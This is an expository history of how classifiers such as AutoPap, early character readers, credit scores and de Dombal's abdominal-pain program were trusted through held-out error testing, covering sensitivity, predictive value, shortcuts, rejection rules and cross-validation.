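# How practitioners trusted pattern recognizers they could not explain before deep learning

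## What it means to trust a classifier without an explanation

In May 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine called AutoPap to do the first reading of Pap smears, the slides of cervical cells that laboratories check for early signs of cancer. The FDA's entry for the device, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allows up to 25% of the slides that the machine processes successfully to go without human review.

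Many similar classifiers came before AutoPap. From the 1950s on, engineers, doctors, banks and regulators used machines and formulas to sort things into classes, and in many cases nobody who used them could explain an individual decision. Post offices used them to read addresses, and lenders used them to reject applicants. Any trust these devices earned came mostly from tests of how often they were right, so it matters what such tests measure and what they can miss.

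### Building a classifier from examples

A classifier, or pattern recognizer in the older vocabulary, is a procedure that assigns an input to one of several classes: a slide to "normal" or "needs review", a scrawled mark to one of the ten digits. Its builders seldom write the rule by hand. They start from a training set, a collection of examples whose right answers they already have, and turn each example into a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ (the size of a cell's nucleus, say, or how darkly it stains). The simplest useful rule multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

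score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier flags the case if the score reaches a fixed threshold. Training adjusts the weights, nearly always by computer, until most examples of one class score above the threshold and most examples of the other score below it. A neural network stacks many weighted sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function to each result before passing it to the next layer, so it may have thousands or billions of weights where a scoring formula has ten. In both cases, the builders choose the examples and the general form of the rule, but training sets the weights, so nobody can give a reason for choosing 0.31 as the seventh weight.

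A flexible enough classifier can memorize its training set, so builders count its errors on a held-out test set of examples that were not used in training.

### Three kinds of opacity

An opaque classifier is one whose users cannot say why it gave a particular answer. That can happen because the formula is too complex to follow, because nobody knows the mechanism behind it, or because its owner keeps it secret. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law-review article, complained that writers on algorithms run these problems together, although each calls for a different response. (They add a further obstacle, the training it takes to read computer code, which has little to do with classifiers in particular.)

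They call an excessively complex model "inscrutable" and tie this to four mathematical properties. People can follow a model more easily if it is linear, so that equal steps in an input produce equal steps in the output; if it is monotonic, so that raising an input only ever moves the output in one direction; if it is continuous, without sudden jumps; and if it has few variables. A weighted sum of five measurements meets all four conditions. A neural network with hundreds of inputs usually fails at least on linearity and the number of variables, and a person can no longer work out in their head what it would do with a new case. The networks that read handwritten cheques, estimated the risk of death from pneumonia, diagnosed heart attacks and helped to control aircraft were all opaque in this way, and their engineers could print out every weight but learn very little from them.

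Complexity makes both a classifier's outputs and its training hard to explain. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between "inference opacity", where experts cannot say why a model gives a particular output for a given input, and "training opacity", where they cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights. Builders cannot predict the finished classifier from its training data because small changes to the data, even to the order of the examples, can produce a different model.

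A separate problem is that people may not know why a rule works, even when the rule is short. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. Anyone could read and apply such a rule without knowing why fruit predicts shoes. Selbst and Barocas call such rules "nonintuitive", meaning that people cannot judge them by intuition. The clearest medical example is the gene signatures that doctors began using in the 2000s to predict whether a cancer would return. A signature may combine the activity of a few dozen genes by simple arithmetic, but nobody can tell from the arithmetic why these genes, rather than others, predict recurrence. Credit scores raise the same problem in a milder form, since a lender can see that an applicant lost points for a short time at one address without knowing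 why that item is related to repayment.

Finally, a classifier may be unexplained because its owner keeps it secret. Companies do this to protect an investment or to stop people from gaming the inputs, and Selbst and Barocas point out that decisions made without an algorithm can easily rest on secret grounds too. Commercial credit scores are secret in this sense, as are the computer aids for reading mammograms and AutoPap, whose sorting algorithms Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* (1998) described only as "proprietary technology". Disclosure would end the secrecy, but it might well reveal one of the other two problems. AutoPap's rival PAPNET used neural networks, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, and a laboratory with all of PAPNET's weights would hardly have been better able to explain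 the system's output.

### Counting the errors

To score a classifier, testers need a ground truth, the answer they will take as correct. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994), a short statistical note for doctors, compares liver scan results with the findings of biopsy, surgery or post-mortem. Such a comparison gives the test's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases it does not flag.

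Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as well as the test. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text, illustrates this by using CK, a blood measurement that tends to be high after a heart attack, to tell heart attacks from angina. The lowest value among the heart-attack patients is 90, so a threshold of 80 catches every heart attack, for a sensitivity of 100%. But only 42% of the angina patients fall below 80, so more than half would be wrongly flagged as having heart attacks. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but once it passes 90, the test begins to miss heart attacks.

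The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and coin-tossing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it does not give the number of errors at the threshold a clinic will use.

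Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely a positive result is to be right. Altman and Bland's second note, *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994), stresses that sensitivity and specificity do not provide this. The positive predictive value does, because it is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. If 10 people in 1,000 are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will on average flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, so only about 8% of its positive results are right.

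| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test catches 9 of the 10 ill people. It also flags a tenth of the 990 healthy ones, which makes 99 false alarms, and so only 9 alarms in 108, about 8%, are right. In general, if p is the share of people who are ill,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

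If 500 of the thousand people were ill, the same test would give 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. This is why, as Greenhalgh's *How to read a paper* tells doctors, a good diagnostic test is not necessarily a good screening test, and why general practitioners distrust tests that researchers developed only on hospital patients.

The table also shows that some figures can make a test look better than it is when a disease is rare. The test is right for 900 of the 1,000 people, but a "test" that passed everybody would be right for 990 and find no illness. Of the 892 people without an alarm, 891 are healthy, or 99.9%, but 99% of the whole group was healthy to begin with. A laboratory that sets slides aside unread relies on a figure like that 99.9%.

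### Shortcuts

All these measures depend on the test cases resembling the ones the classifier will meet later. A shortcut is a feature that tracks the right answer in the collected data but not where the classifier will be used. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of modern networks result from relying on shortcuts. They noted related findings in animal psychology and in education, where a pupil can pass an exam without understanding the subject. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes how an image recognition network may rely on background or texture, and so label the same object differently in different surroundings.

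Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on slides, taking the cancerous ones from an archive and the normal ones from last month's work. If the archive slides have faded, fading separates the two classes perfectly, and the training procedure has no basis for separating fading from disease. The classifier also does very well on the held-out slides, because they come from the same two sources, but it fails on the first fresh slide with cancer. A test on slides from another hospital, known as external validation, is much more likely to expose the fault, but it will also miss a shortcut that both hospitals share.

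A notorious case from 2016 shows that a classifier can score well and still not deserve trust. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of them of people without criminal convictions. Durán (2025) reports in *Beyond transparency* that the network reached an AUC of 0.954. He describes this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, which is not what an AUC measures. To rule out mere memorization, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on the same photos with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48%, no better than chance. But shuffling the labels breaks their link to every feature of the photos, including any accidental difference in how the two sets came about, so a network that relied entirely on such a difference would also have dropped to chance. Durán argues more broadly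 that, however accurately the network sorts these photos, nobody is justified in believing on the basis of facial traits that a person is a criminal.

### Two grounds for trust

Durán uses the case to separate two grounds for believing an algorithm's output. The first, which he calls transparency, is that somebody has traced how the algorithm got from the input to this output, and the user has reason to think the account is true. The second is "computational reliabilism", on which a belief in the output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. This adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that beliefs are justified if they come from a reliable process, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Doctors relied on the second ground when they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone found out how it relieves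 pain.

A record of success gives weaker support than a proof would. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) refers to "defeasible reasons" to act on a reliable process's outputs, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn. Durán wants a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases. Past results are only evidence of that propensity, and he asks for other evidence too: sound coding and maintenance, a fit with established science, and scrutiny by a competent community. The face classifier had its AUC but little of this other evidence. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued since 2001 over whether a record of accurate prediction can ever be enough by itself.

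Even people who think a good track record can be enough to justify trusting a classifier have to ask which cases the record covers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that reliability can be assessed at many levels, and the results can differ. A program might be more reliable than doctors across all patients but less reliable for those under forty, so the advice to follow whichever is more reliable doesn't settle which to follow for a 35-year-old. The record therefore has to state which cases the classifier was tested on. Medical studies long tended to leave out such details. Greenhalgh cites a finding that only 27% of published studies of diagnostic tests specified the age, sex, symptoms or severity of illness of the people tested, along with the rules for including them.

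It also has to state what the testers judged the answers against. *Diagnostic Accuracy*, a checklist from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, tells readers to look for an appropriate reference standard and for blinding, so that whoever interprets one test does not know the result of the other. A pathologist who has already seen the machine's answer may be swayed by it, which would raise the machine's score without making it more accurate. The reference standard also limits what the test can measure. If the standard is the opinion of three experts, a classifier that correctly detects something all three missed will be marked wrong.

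A classifier's measured error rate can also depend on the people working alongside it. A classifier with a reject option, a rule for passing doubtful cases to a person, may show a very low error rate on the cases it keeps, but that rate doesn't show how well it would do on all of them. AutoPap's approval required trained staff to run it under supervision, a second manual review of at least 15% of slides, and the exclusion of slides that the laboratory had marked "high risk", so a figure obtained under those terms describes the combined performance of the laboratory and the machine.

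### The FDA's routes to market

In the United States, the evidence that the maker of a medical classifier must produce depends on the device's risk, under a system that Congress set up in 1976. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices, requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. Automated Pap screeners had to take this route (*Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*). 510(k) clearance, for devices of low to moderate risk, requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called its "predicate". The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA used it for the Genius system, a recent AI reader of Pap slides that picks out suspicious cells and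 shows them to a person. A "cleared" device can therefore have much less evidence behind it than an "approved" one, and Medical Economics (2026) notes that many devices reach the market with little or no clinical data. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

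## The held-out test in early pattern recognition, 1955 to 1975

Researchers worked out how to measure a classifier's errors largely while trying to make computers read letters and digits. In the late 1950s clerks typed much of the input for computers onto punched cards, so a machine that could read a page had commercial value. Characters also suited research because anyone could supply examples and check the answers. Several American laboratories published recognition methods, but only the inventors of each method had evaluated it, and the papers were often vague about where the test characters came from, as Orr and Kang point out in *AI as a Sport* (2024), a history of how the field came to rely on shared test data.

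### Learning letters from random pairs

*Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) describes a method tried out at the Sandia Corporation in Albuquerque. An image of a character falls on a grid of 150 photocells, each of which registers dark (1) or light (0). The computer divides the cells at random into 75 pairs, each of which can be in one of four states (00, 01, 10 or 11). For each of 36 characters, the memory holds one bit for every state of every pair, or 10,800 bits in all. For each training image of an I, the computer finds the state of each pair and switches on the "I" bit for that state. To read an unknown character, it finds the 75 states that the new image produces, counts how many of the matching bits are on for each character, and chooses the character with the highest count.

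The method works because the shape of a letter rules out some states for some pairs, no matter how the letter shifts on the grid. It is also an early example of an opaque classifier. The pairs are random, so a score of 61 for "A" and 58 for "H" doesn't correspond to a crossbar, a slanting stroke, or anything else a person would cite to explain the choice.

Bledsoe and Browning's method also shows why nobody should test a machine on the patterns used to build it. An image the machine has learned always scores the full 75 for its own character, so the machine can misread it only if another character also scores 75. Bledsoe and Browning also considered larger groups of cells. With all 150 cells in a single group, the machine would make no errors on its training set, but it would be useless because it would recognize only exact copies of the images it had learned.

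Bledsoe and Browning reported reading "unlearned" characters with no errors on typewritten numbers, 78.4% correct on hand-printed characters (an average over five random pairings) and about a third correct on handwriting. But they had very few alphabets. When the machine used single cells and learned only one hand-printed alphabet, its score ranged from 39% to 72%. They also tried many arrangements, and their table for hand print lists eleven, with scores from 28% to 100%. The best one used context by matching whole words against a vocabulary of 677 common short words, and Bledsoe and Browning conceded that a larger vocabulary would lower the score.

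Trying many variations on a small set of test characters is a milder form of testing on the training set. Suppose twenty methods all have a true error rate of 5%, and each is tested on 100 characters. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one method makes no more than one error is slightly better than even. A researcher who reports only that method will believe it is far better than the others.

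### Highleyman's characters

At Bell Telephone Laboratories, W. H. Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner that turned handwritten symbols into punched cards. They collected 1,800 characters by having 50 people write the 26 letters and ten digits, and tested other laboratories' methods on them. When they repeated Bledsoe and Browning's method, it got 19.6% of the characters right instead of 78.4%, according to Orr and Kang.

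Part of the reason may be a weakness that Bledsoe and Browning had themselves described. As the machine learns more varied examples, more bits switch on, until almost any image scores highly for almost every character, a problem that would hardly show with only a few alphabets.

Bledsoe then ran the method on Highleyman's characters himself. He trained it on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other ten, and still got about 60% of the characters wrong, according to Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Orr and Kang say this was probably the first documented train-test split, but that is doubtful. Benjamin Recht, in remarks reposted by the essayist gwern, credits the idea to Highleyman's doctoral thesis, and psychologists who built aptitude tests were already discussing the need to check a formula on new people in 1951.

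Bledsoe split the data well, because the test measured how accurately the machine read handwriting from people whose writing was not in the training data. If he had drawn the test characters at random from the whole collection, most would have come from people whose other letters had been used for training.

### How far to trust an error rate

Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) turned these concerns into a method. It describes using one set of sample patterns to design a machine and another to test it, and examines how well the test result estimates the machine's true error rate.

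If a machine has a true error rate e, and the test cases are independent draws from the patterns it will meet, the chance of exactly k errors in n cases follows the binomial distribution:

P(k errors) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The best single estimate of the true error rate e is k/n, which everybody already used. Highleyman added a confidence interval, the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 5 errors in 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. A machine with a true rate of 1.6% would make five or more errors 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 11.3% would make five or fewer 2.5% of the time. The true rate might therefore be a third of the measured 5%, or twice as high. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the measured rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to between 3.7% and 6.5%. The width is roughly proportional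 to one over the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. The chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives e ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 3%. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.)

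Highleyman read off intervals from a published chart for nine results by other researchers. Six of them were:

| Task | Test cases | Measured error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-printed numbers | 480 | 9% | 7–12% |
| Hand-printed letters and digits (Bledsoe and Browning) | 180 | 21.6% | 13–29% |
| Hand-printed letters and digits (another method) | 112 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Unsegmented handwritten letters | 412 | 41.1% | 37–46% |
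| Spoken digits | 99 | 6% | 2–12% |
| Spoken digits (another method) | 20 | 0% | 0–18% |

He warned against ranking the methods by these numbers, since some of the problems were harder than others. One speech recognizer made no errors, but it was tested on only 20 spoken digits. The intervals show that its true error rate could easily have been higher than that of the other speech recognizer, which got 6% wrong in its test.

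Highleyman attached three cautions to his table. He was not certain that every experimenter had used different patterns for design and for testing. He had to assume that each class appeared in the test in the same proportion as in real life, but most experimenters used equal numbers of every character, even though E is much more common than Q. He also had to assume that the patterns were a fair sample of the real world, neither unusually neat nor unusually messy.

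Bledsoe and Browning's result shows how much depends on that last assumption. The upper end of their interval was 29% error, but the same method got about 80% of Highleyman's characters wrong. The interval accounts for chance variation in sampling patterns from one source, but not for a change of source.

The margin of error can also be too narrow within one source, because characters by the same person are not independent. Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 360 characters, but if one of them had unusual handwriting, the machine might misread most of that person's 36. The number of writers then matters more than the number of characters. Dependence also affects how well a machine reads whole numbers. A machine that reads 99% of single digits correctly would read about 95% of five-digit postcodes correctly if its errors were independent, but the true figure can't be calculated from the single-digit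 score. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled numbers from digits by the same writer and found that classifiers can do well on isolated digits but poorly on whole numbers.

### Dividing a limited supply of examples

Examples were hard to get. Highleyman mentions radar returns from missiles and decoys, which required costly trials, and records of cancer patients, which were limited in number. So he asked how an experimenter with a fixed number of examples should divide them between designing the recognizer and testing it.

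Suppose the best machine that a method could produce has an error rate e₀. A machine designed from only m examples of each class will do somewhat worse, on average by about b/m, where b is a constant that depends on the method and the problem. With t examples in all and p classes, n = t − pm examples remain for the test. The experimenter measures the machine's error rate and subtracts b/m to estimate e₀. The variance of that estimate is approximately

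(1 − e₀) × (e₀ + pb/(t − n)) / n.

A larger test sample makes the division by n more favourable, but it leaves fewer examples for design and so raises the term pb/(t − n). Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero, and writing x = n/t for the share of examples used in the test, gives

(2x − 1)/(1 − x)² = e₀t/(pb).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so x, the test share, cannot be less than one half. It should grow as the total number of examples grows. In one of Highleyman's cases, with two classes, 1,000 examples and a best possible error rate of 5%, the experimenter should design the machine with 50 examples and test it with 950.

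Few people have used this proportion, which looks extravagant beside the fifth of the writers that Bledsoe had kept for his test. Highleyman was trying to measure how good a method could be, so that an experimenter could choose between methods. Once the choice was made, he advised redesigning the machine with all the examples. His derivation also assumes that b/m is small, meaning that the machine is already close to its best, which is plausible for a simple formula designed from 50 examples but not for a network with thousands of weights. His reasons for keeping the two samples apart do not depend on the proportion.

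### A shared set of test data

Other laboratories began asking for the 1,800 characters, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail them to anyone who would pay for copying and postage. In his announcement, quoted by Orr and Kang, he called the collection an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He had received more than 50 requests by August 1967, according to *Document Systems Analysis*, a talk on the history of test data by Nagy (2010), who helped organize its distribution.

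Error rates were high. Hardt and Recht report that C. K. Chow's method had an error rate of 41.7%, even though it took account of the relation between neighbouring points in the image. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data* (1968), Munson, Duda and Hart put the range for general statistical methods at 42% to 60%, and reduced the error rate to 32% by detecting edges in the image before classifying it. They also estimated the lowest error rate that human readers could reach on the same characters, which was well below the machine's, and proposed it as the standard for judging machines. Some characters are illegible after a coarse scanner has reduced them to a small grid of black and white squares, so it makes little sense to fault a classifier for misreading them. Munson later collected larger files of hand-printed text and published results on their legibility alongside the machine's performance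 in *Computer Recognition of Hand-printed Text* (1969).

A committee of the engineers' society IEEE asked Nagy in 1967 to look into supplying reference data, and by June 1973 it had sold 60 data sets. The catalogue lists data gathered in different ways. Toshiba's 10,000 handwritten digits came partly from live mail from all over Japan. Honeywell gave nine people simple printing rules, and its staff then selected from the samples they contributed. A low error rate on Honeywell's digits would be weaker evidence than one on Toshiba's that a machine could read the public's handwriting, however many digits the test included.

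Sharing data let researchers compare methods fairly, but it also encouraged them to adjust their methods to the same examples. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the result in modern research, where models become fitted to accidents of a popular test set and their scores stop reflecting how well they perform elsewhere. Highleyman's characters are no longer available, and when Recht wrote about them in 2021, he had to ask his readers whether anybody still had a copy.

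### Declining to answer

Highleyman estimated a rejection rate as well as an error rate, because many reading machines could reject a character instead of naming it. Chow described the best rule for rejecting characters in 1957, and in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) he worked out how much each rejection reduces the error rate.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs t, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the expense of having a person look. For a given image, let m be the probability of the most likely class. Naming that class will be wrong with probability 1 − m, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − m. The cost of declining is t. The machine should therefore decline whenever 1 − m is greater than t, or in other words when

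m < 1 − t.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 characters, the most likely class has a probability of 0.99 for 800 characters, 0.90 for 150 and 0.60 for 50.

| Cost of a rejection, t | Declines when m is below | Rejected | Expected errors | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 43 | 4.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 50 | 23 | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 200 | 8 | 1.0% |

Rejecting the 50 worst characters prevents 20 errors, or one for every two and a half rejections. Rejecting the next 150 prevents only 15, or one for every ten. In general, each additional rejection prevents fewer errors as the machine becomes more cautious. When the threshold t is lowered slightly, the newly rejected cases have an error probability of almost exactly t, so each rejection prevents t errors on average.

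Early machines could reject much of their input rather than risk errors. Nagy reports that an IBM reader processing typed pages for the US Social Security Administration took in about 33 million lines in the last quarter of 1965. It recognized 16 million, could not read at least one character in another 4 million, and rejected the whole page containing the line for 12 million more. Designers of mail and cheque readers later set their thresholds by the same trade-off between rejections and errors.

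Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. The scores in Bledsoe and Browning's method, for instance, are counts out of 75, and a count of 70 does not mean that the machine is right 93% of the time. Someone has to check on separate data how often each score is correct. Even accurate probabilities apply only to the kinds of input used to estimate them. A machine built to recognize 36 characters divides all the probability among those 36, so it may classify a coffee stain as "O" with high confidence and not reject it.

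### Using every example for both purposes

Highleyman's paper ended with an open problem. Using all the examples for both design and testing gave unreliable results, but he suspected that partial overlap might be better than none. Lachenbruch and Mickey (1968), in *Estimation of Error Rates in Discriminant Analysis*, studied a solution now known as leave-one-out testing. The experimenter sets aside one example, builds the classifier from all the others, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process for every example. Each example is thus used once as a test case, for a classifier built without it.

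The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, shows what held-out testing achieves. It makes no errors on its own training set, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, because each example is most similar to itself (leaving aside identical examples with different labels). With leave-one-out testing, each example has to take its label from a different one, and the error rate on coin-toss labels rises to roughly 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

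Cross-validation generalizes the idea. The experimenter divides the examples into, say, ten parts and leaves out each part in turn, which requires ten classifiers rather than one for each example. Each classifier is built from nine-tenths of the data, so the resulting error rate tends to slightly overestimate that of the final classifier, which is built from all of it.

In *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Stone (1974) distinguished two uses of cross-validation that people easily confuse: choosing among methods and assessing the method chosen. If an experimenter tries a hundred settings and reports the lowest cross-validated error, that figure is too low, for the same reason that the best result among twenty equally good methods makes that method look better than it is. A fair assessment has to repeat the whole selection process in each round, using only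 the examples that were not left out. This includes any early step that used the labels, such as picking the measurements that best separate the classes.

Cross-validation can also give misleading results if related examples are in both the training and test sets. With several alphabets from each writer, leaving out one character at a time would leave dozens by the same writer in the training set. The remedy is to leave out all of a writer's characters together, as Bledsoe did, or all the data from a hospital or year.

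Splitting a dataset cannot reveal a fault that runs through all of it. If every example came through the same scanner, cross-validation cannot show how well a classifier would work on data from another. For data from more than one source, *SOAK* (2024) describes a form of cross-validation that compares classifiers trained on the same subset as the test cases, on a different subset, and on all subsets. If training on a different subset gives much worse predictions than training on the same one, the two subsets have different patterns.

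### The tanks and the weather

The best-known warning about such faults is a story about a neural network trained to spot tanks. In the version in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), the US Army trained an early network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without them. The network succeeded even on photographs kept out of the training, but failed completely when the researchers took more. Someone eventually noticed that the first photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

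*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reverses the weather, with the tanks under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine. In this version, the researchers take 200 photographs, train the network on half and find that it classifies the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon then finds that the network does no better than chance.

There is little reason to believe that either version happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves call the story a legend. The essayist gwern collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011) and found no report by anyone who had built or tested the failed network. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did train classifiers to find tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in that period on a network that recognized tanks, and suggesting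 that it might only be separating bright pictures from dim ones. Over years of retelling, his suggestion may have turned into a story about an actual failure.

The fault itself is real. It is a shortcut like the faded archive slides, and biologists later called it the "batch effect" when samples processed on different days differed for reasons unrelated to disease. In Yudkowsky's version, the researchers did what Highleyman recommended and kept half of their photographs for the test. Getting 100 correct answers in a row put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, but only for more photographs from the same days, and cross-validation would have given an equally good score. To find the fault, the researchers would have needed photographs of tanks and of empty woods in both kinds of weather, or a test on photographs from a day not used in training.

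## Diagnostic programs and credit scores: proof of accuracy or stated reasons, from 1970

A held-out test shows how often a classifier is right, but it doesn't give a patient or loan applicant the reason for a particular answer. From about 1970, hospitals and lenders tried formulas that turned facts about a person into a probability. People in both fields disagreed about whether a good record of accuracy was enough to justify trusting a formula. Psychologists had started a similar argument in the 1950s.

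### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, a trained expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk puts the facts into a formula fitted to earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as students' grades, whether parolees would reoffend, and how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

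One of these studies compared a formula with counsellors at predicting the first-year grades of students at the University of Minnesota. The formula used only a student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score. The counsellors had both, along with other test results and an interview. For men, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors'. For women, the two correlations were almost equal.

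A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. People are less consistent, and they often never learn how their predictions turned out. But Meehl, who treated patients himself, pointed out that a person can notice something the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Experts who are free to overrule a formula, though, tend to find such exceptions too often.

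In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of experts with formulas and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average, though experts did equally well in many of them. Most of this research compared people with formulas, but it is more useful for a hospital to know whether doctors do better with a formula's help.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Sudden abdominal pain may come from appendicitis, which needs an operation, or from nothing serious, and surgeons often cannot tell which before they operate. F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program to help. A doctor filled in a form about the patient's symptoms and examination, and the program compared the answers with the records of earlier patients, using Bayes' theorem:

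odds after the findings = odds before × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2 × …

Each ratio is the share of patients with one disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients with the other disease who have it. Suppose 85 patients have appendicitis for every 149 with harmless pain, so the starting odds of appendicitis are 0.57. If 70% of appendicitis patients but only 20% of the others say the pain has moved to the lower right, that answer multiplies the odds by 3.5. A kind of tenderness that is three times as common in appendicitis multiplies them by 3. The odds are now about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

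Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. When two signs usually occur together, the program counts the same evidence twice, and its probabilities become too extreme. Later researchers tried to account for links between signs when diagnosing abdominal pain but found no significant gain in accuracy, probably because the right disease can still rank first when the probabilities are too extreme.

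In 1971 de Dombal's team ran the program on 304 patients as they arrived at one surgical unit in Leeds. They entered the facts that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, gathered on first seeing each patient. They kept the program's answer from the surgeons so it could not affect treatment, then compared the program's and the doctors' first-choice diagnoses with the final diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
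|---|---|
| Doctor who admitted the patient | 44.8% |
| House surgeon (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician on the case | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The team scored the program strictly. Its 25 errors included eight patients whose diseases were not on its list and two whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The senior clinicians also had the advantage of often seeing a patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. Even so, the program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognized 75. It mistook harmless pain for appendicitis 6 times, and they did so 27 times. The final diagnoses used to check the answers were less reliable for harmless pain, because that diagnosis often meant only that the patient had recovered without anyone finding a cause.

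The surgeons also improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then moved back towards the old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to collect facts systematically for the computer. If so, the hospital might have seen much of the improvement without the program's answers.

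### Separating the computer from the paper form

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a larger trial, with 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. The diagnostic program now drew on records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The first doctor to see each patient made the correct diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Burst appendices fell from 23.7% of appendicitis cases to 11.5%.

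At four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the system.

| What the doctors had | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Neither forms nor computer (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Structured forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on their own results | at least 68% at every hospital |

The paper form accounted for 11 of the 19 percentage points that doctors gained from forms and computers together. Adams and colleagues separated the effects with a regression analysis and found that forms and computers contributed about equally. Part of the overall gain came from fewer doctors leaving the diagnosis blank, because the researchers counted a blank as an error.

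The design leaves some doubt about the cause. The researchers compared each hospital with its own past instead of assigning patients at random, and doctors who know they are being watched may take more care. The researchers introduced the parts of the system in stages at four centres, partly to allow for this. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The program's own accuracy was 68.2% in the 5,739 cases where doctors ran it and the researchers knew the final diagnosis, far below the 91.8% in Leeds. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the Leeds trial had relied on registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors. If an inexperienced doctor fails to notice tenderness, the program cannot take it into account.

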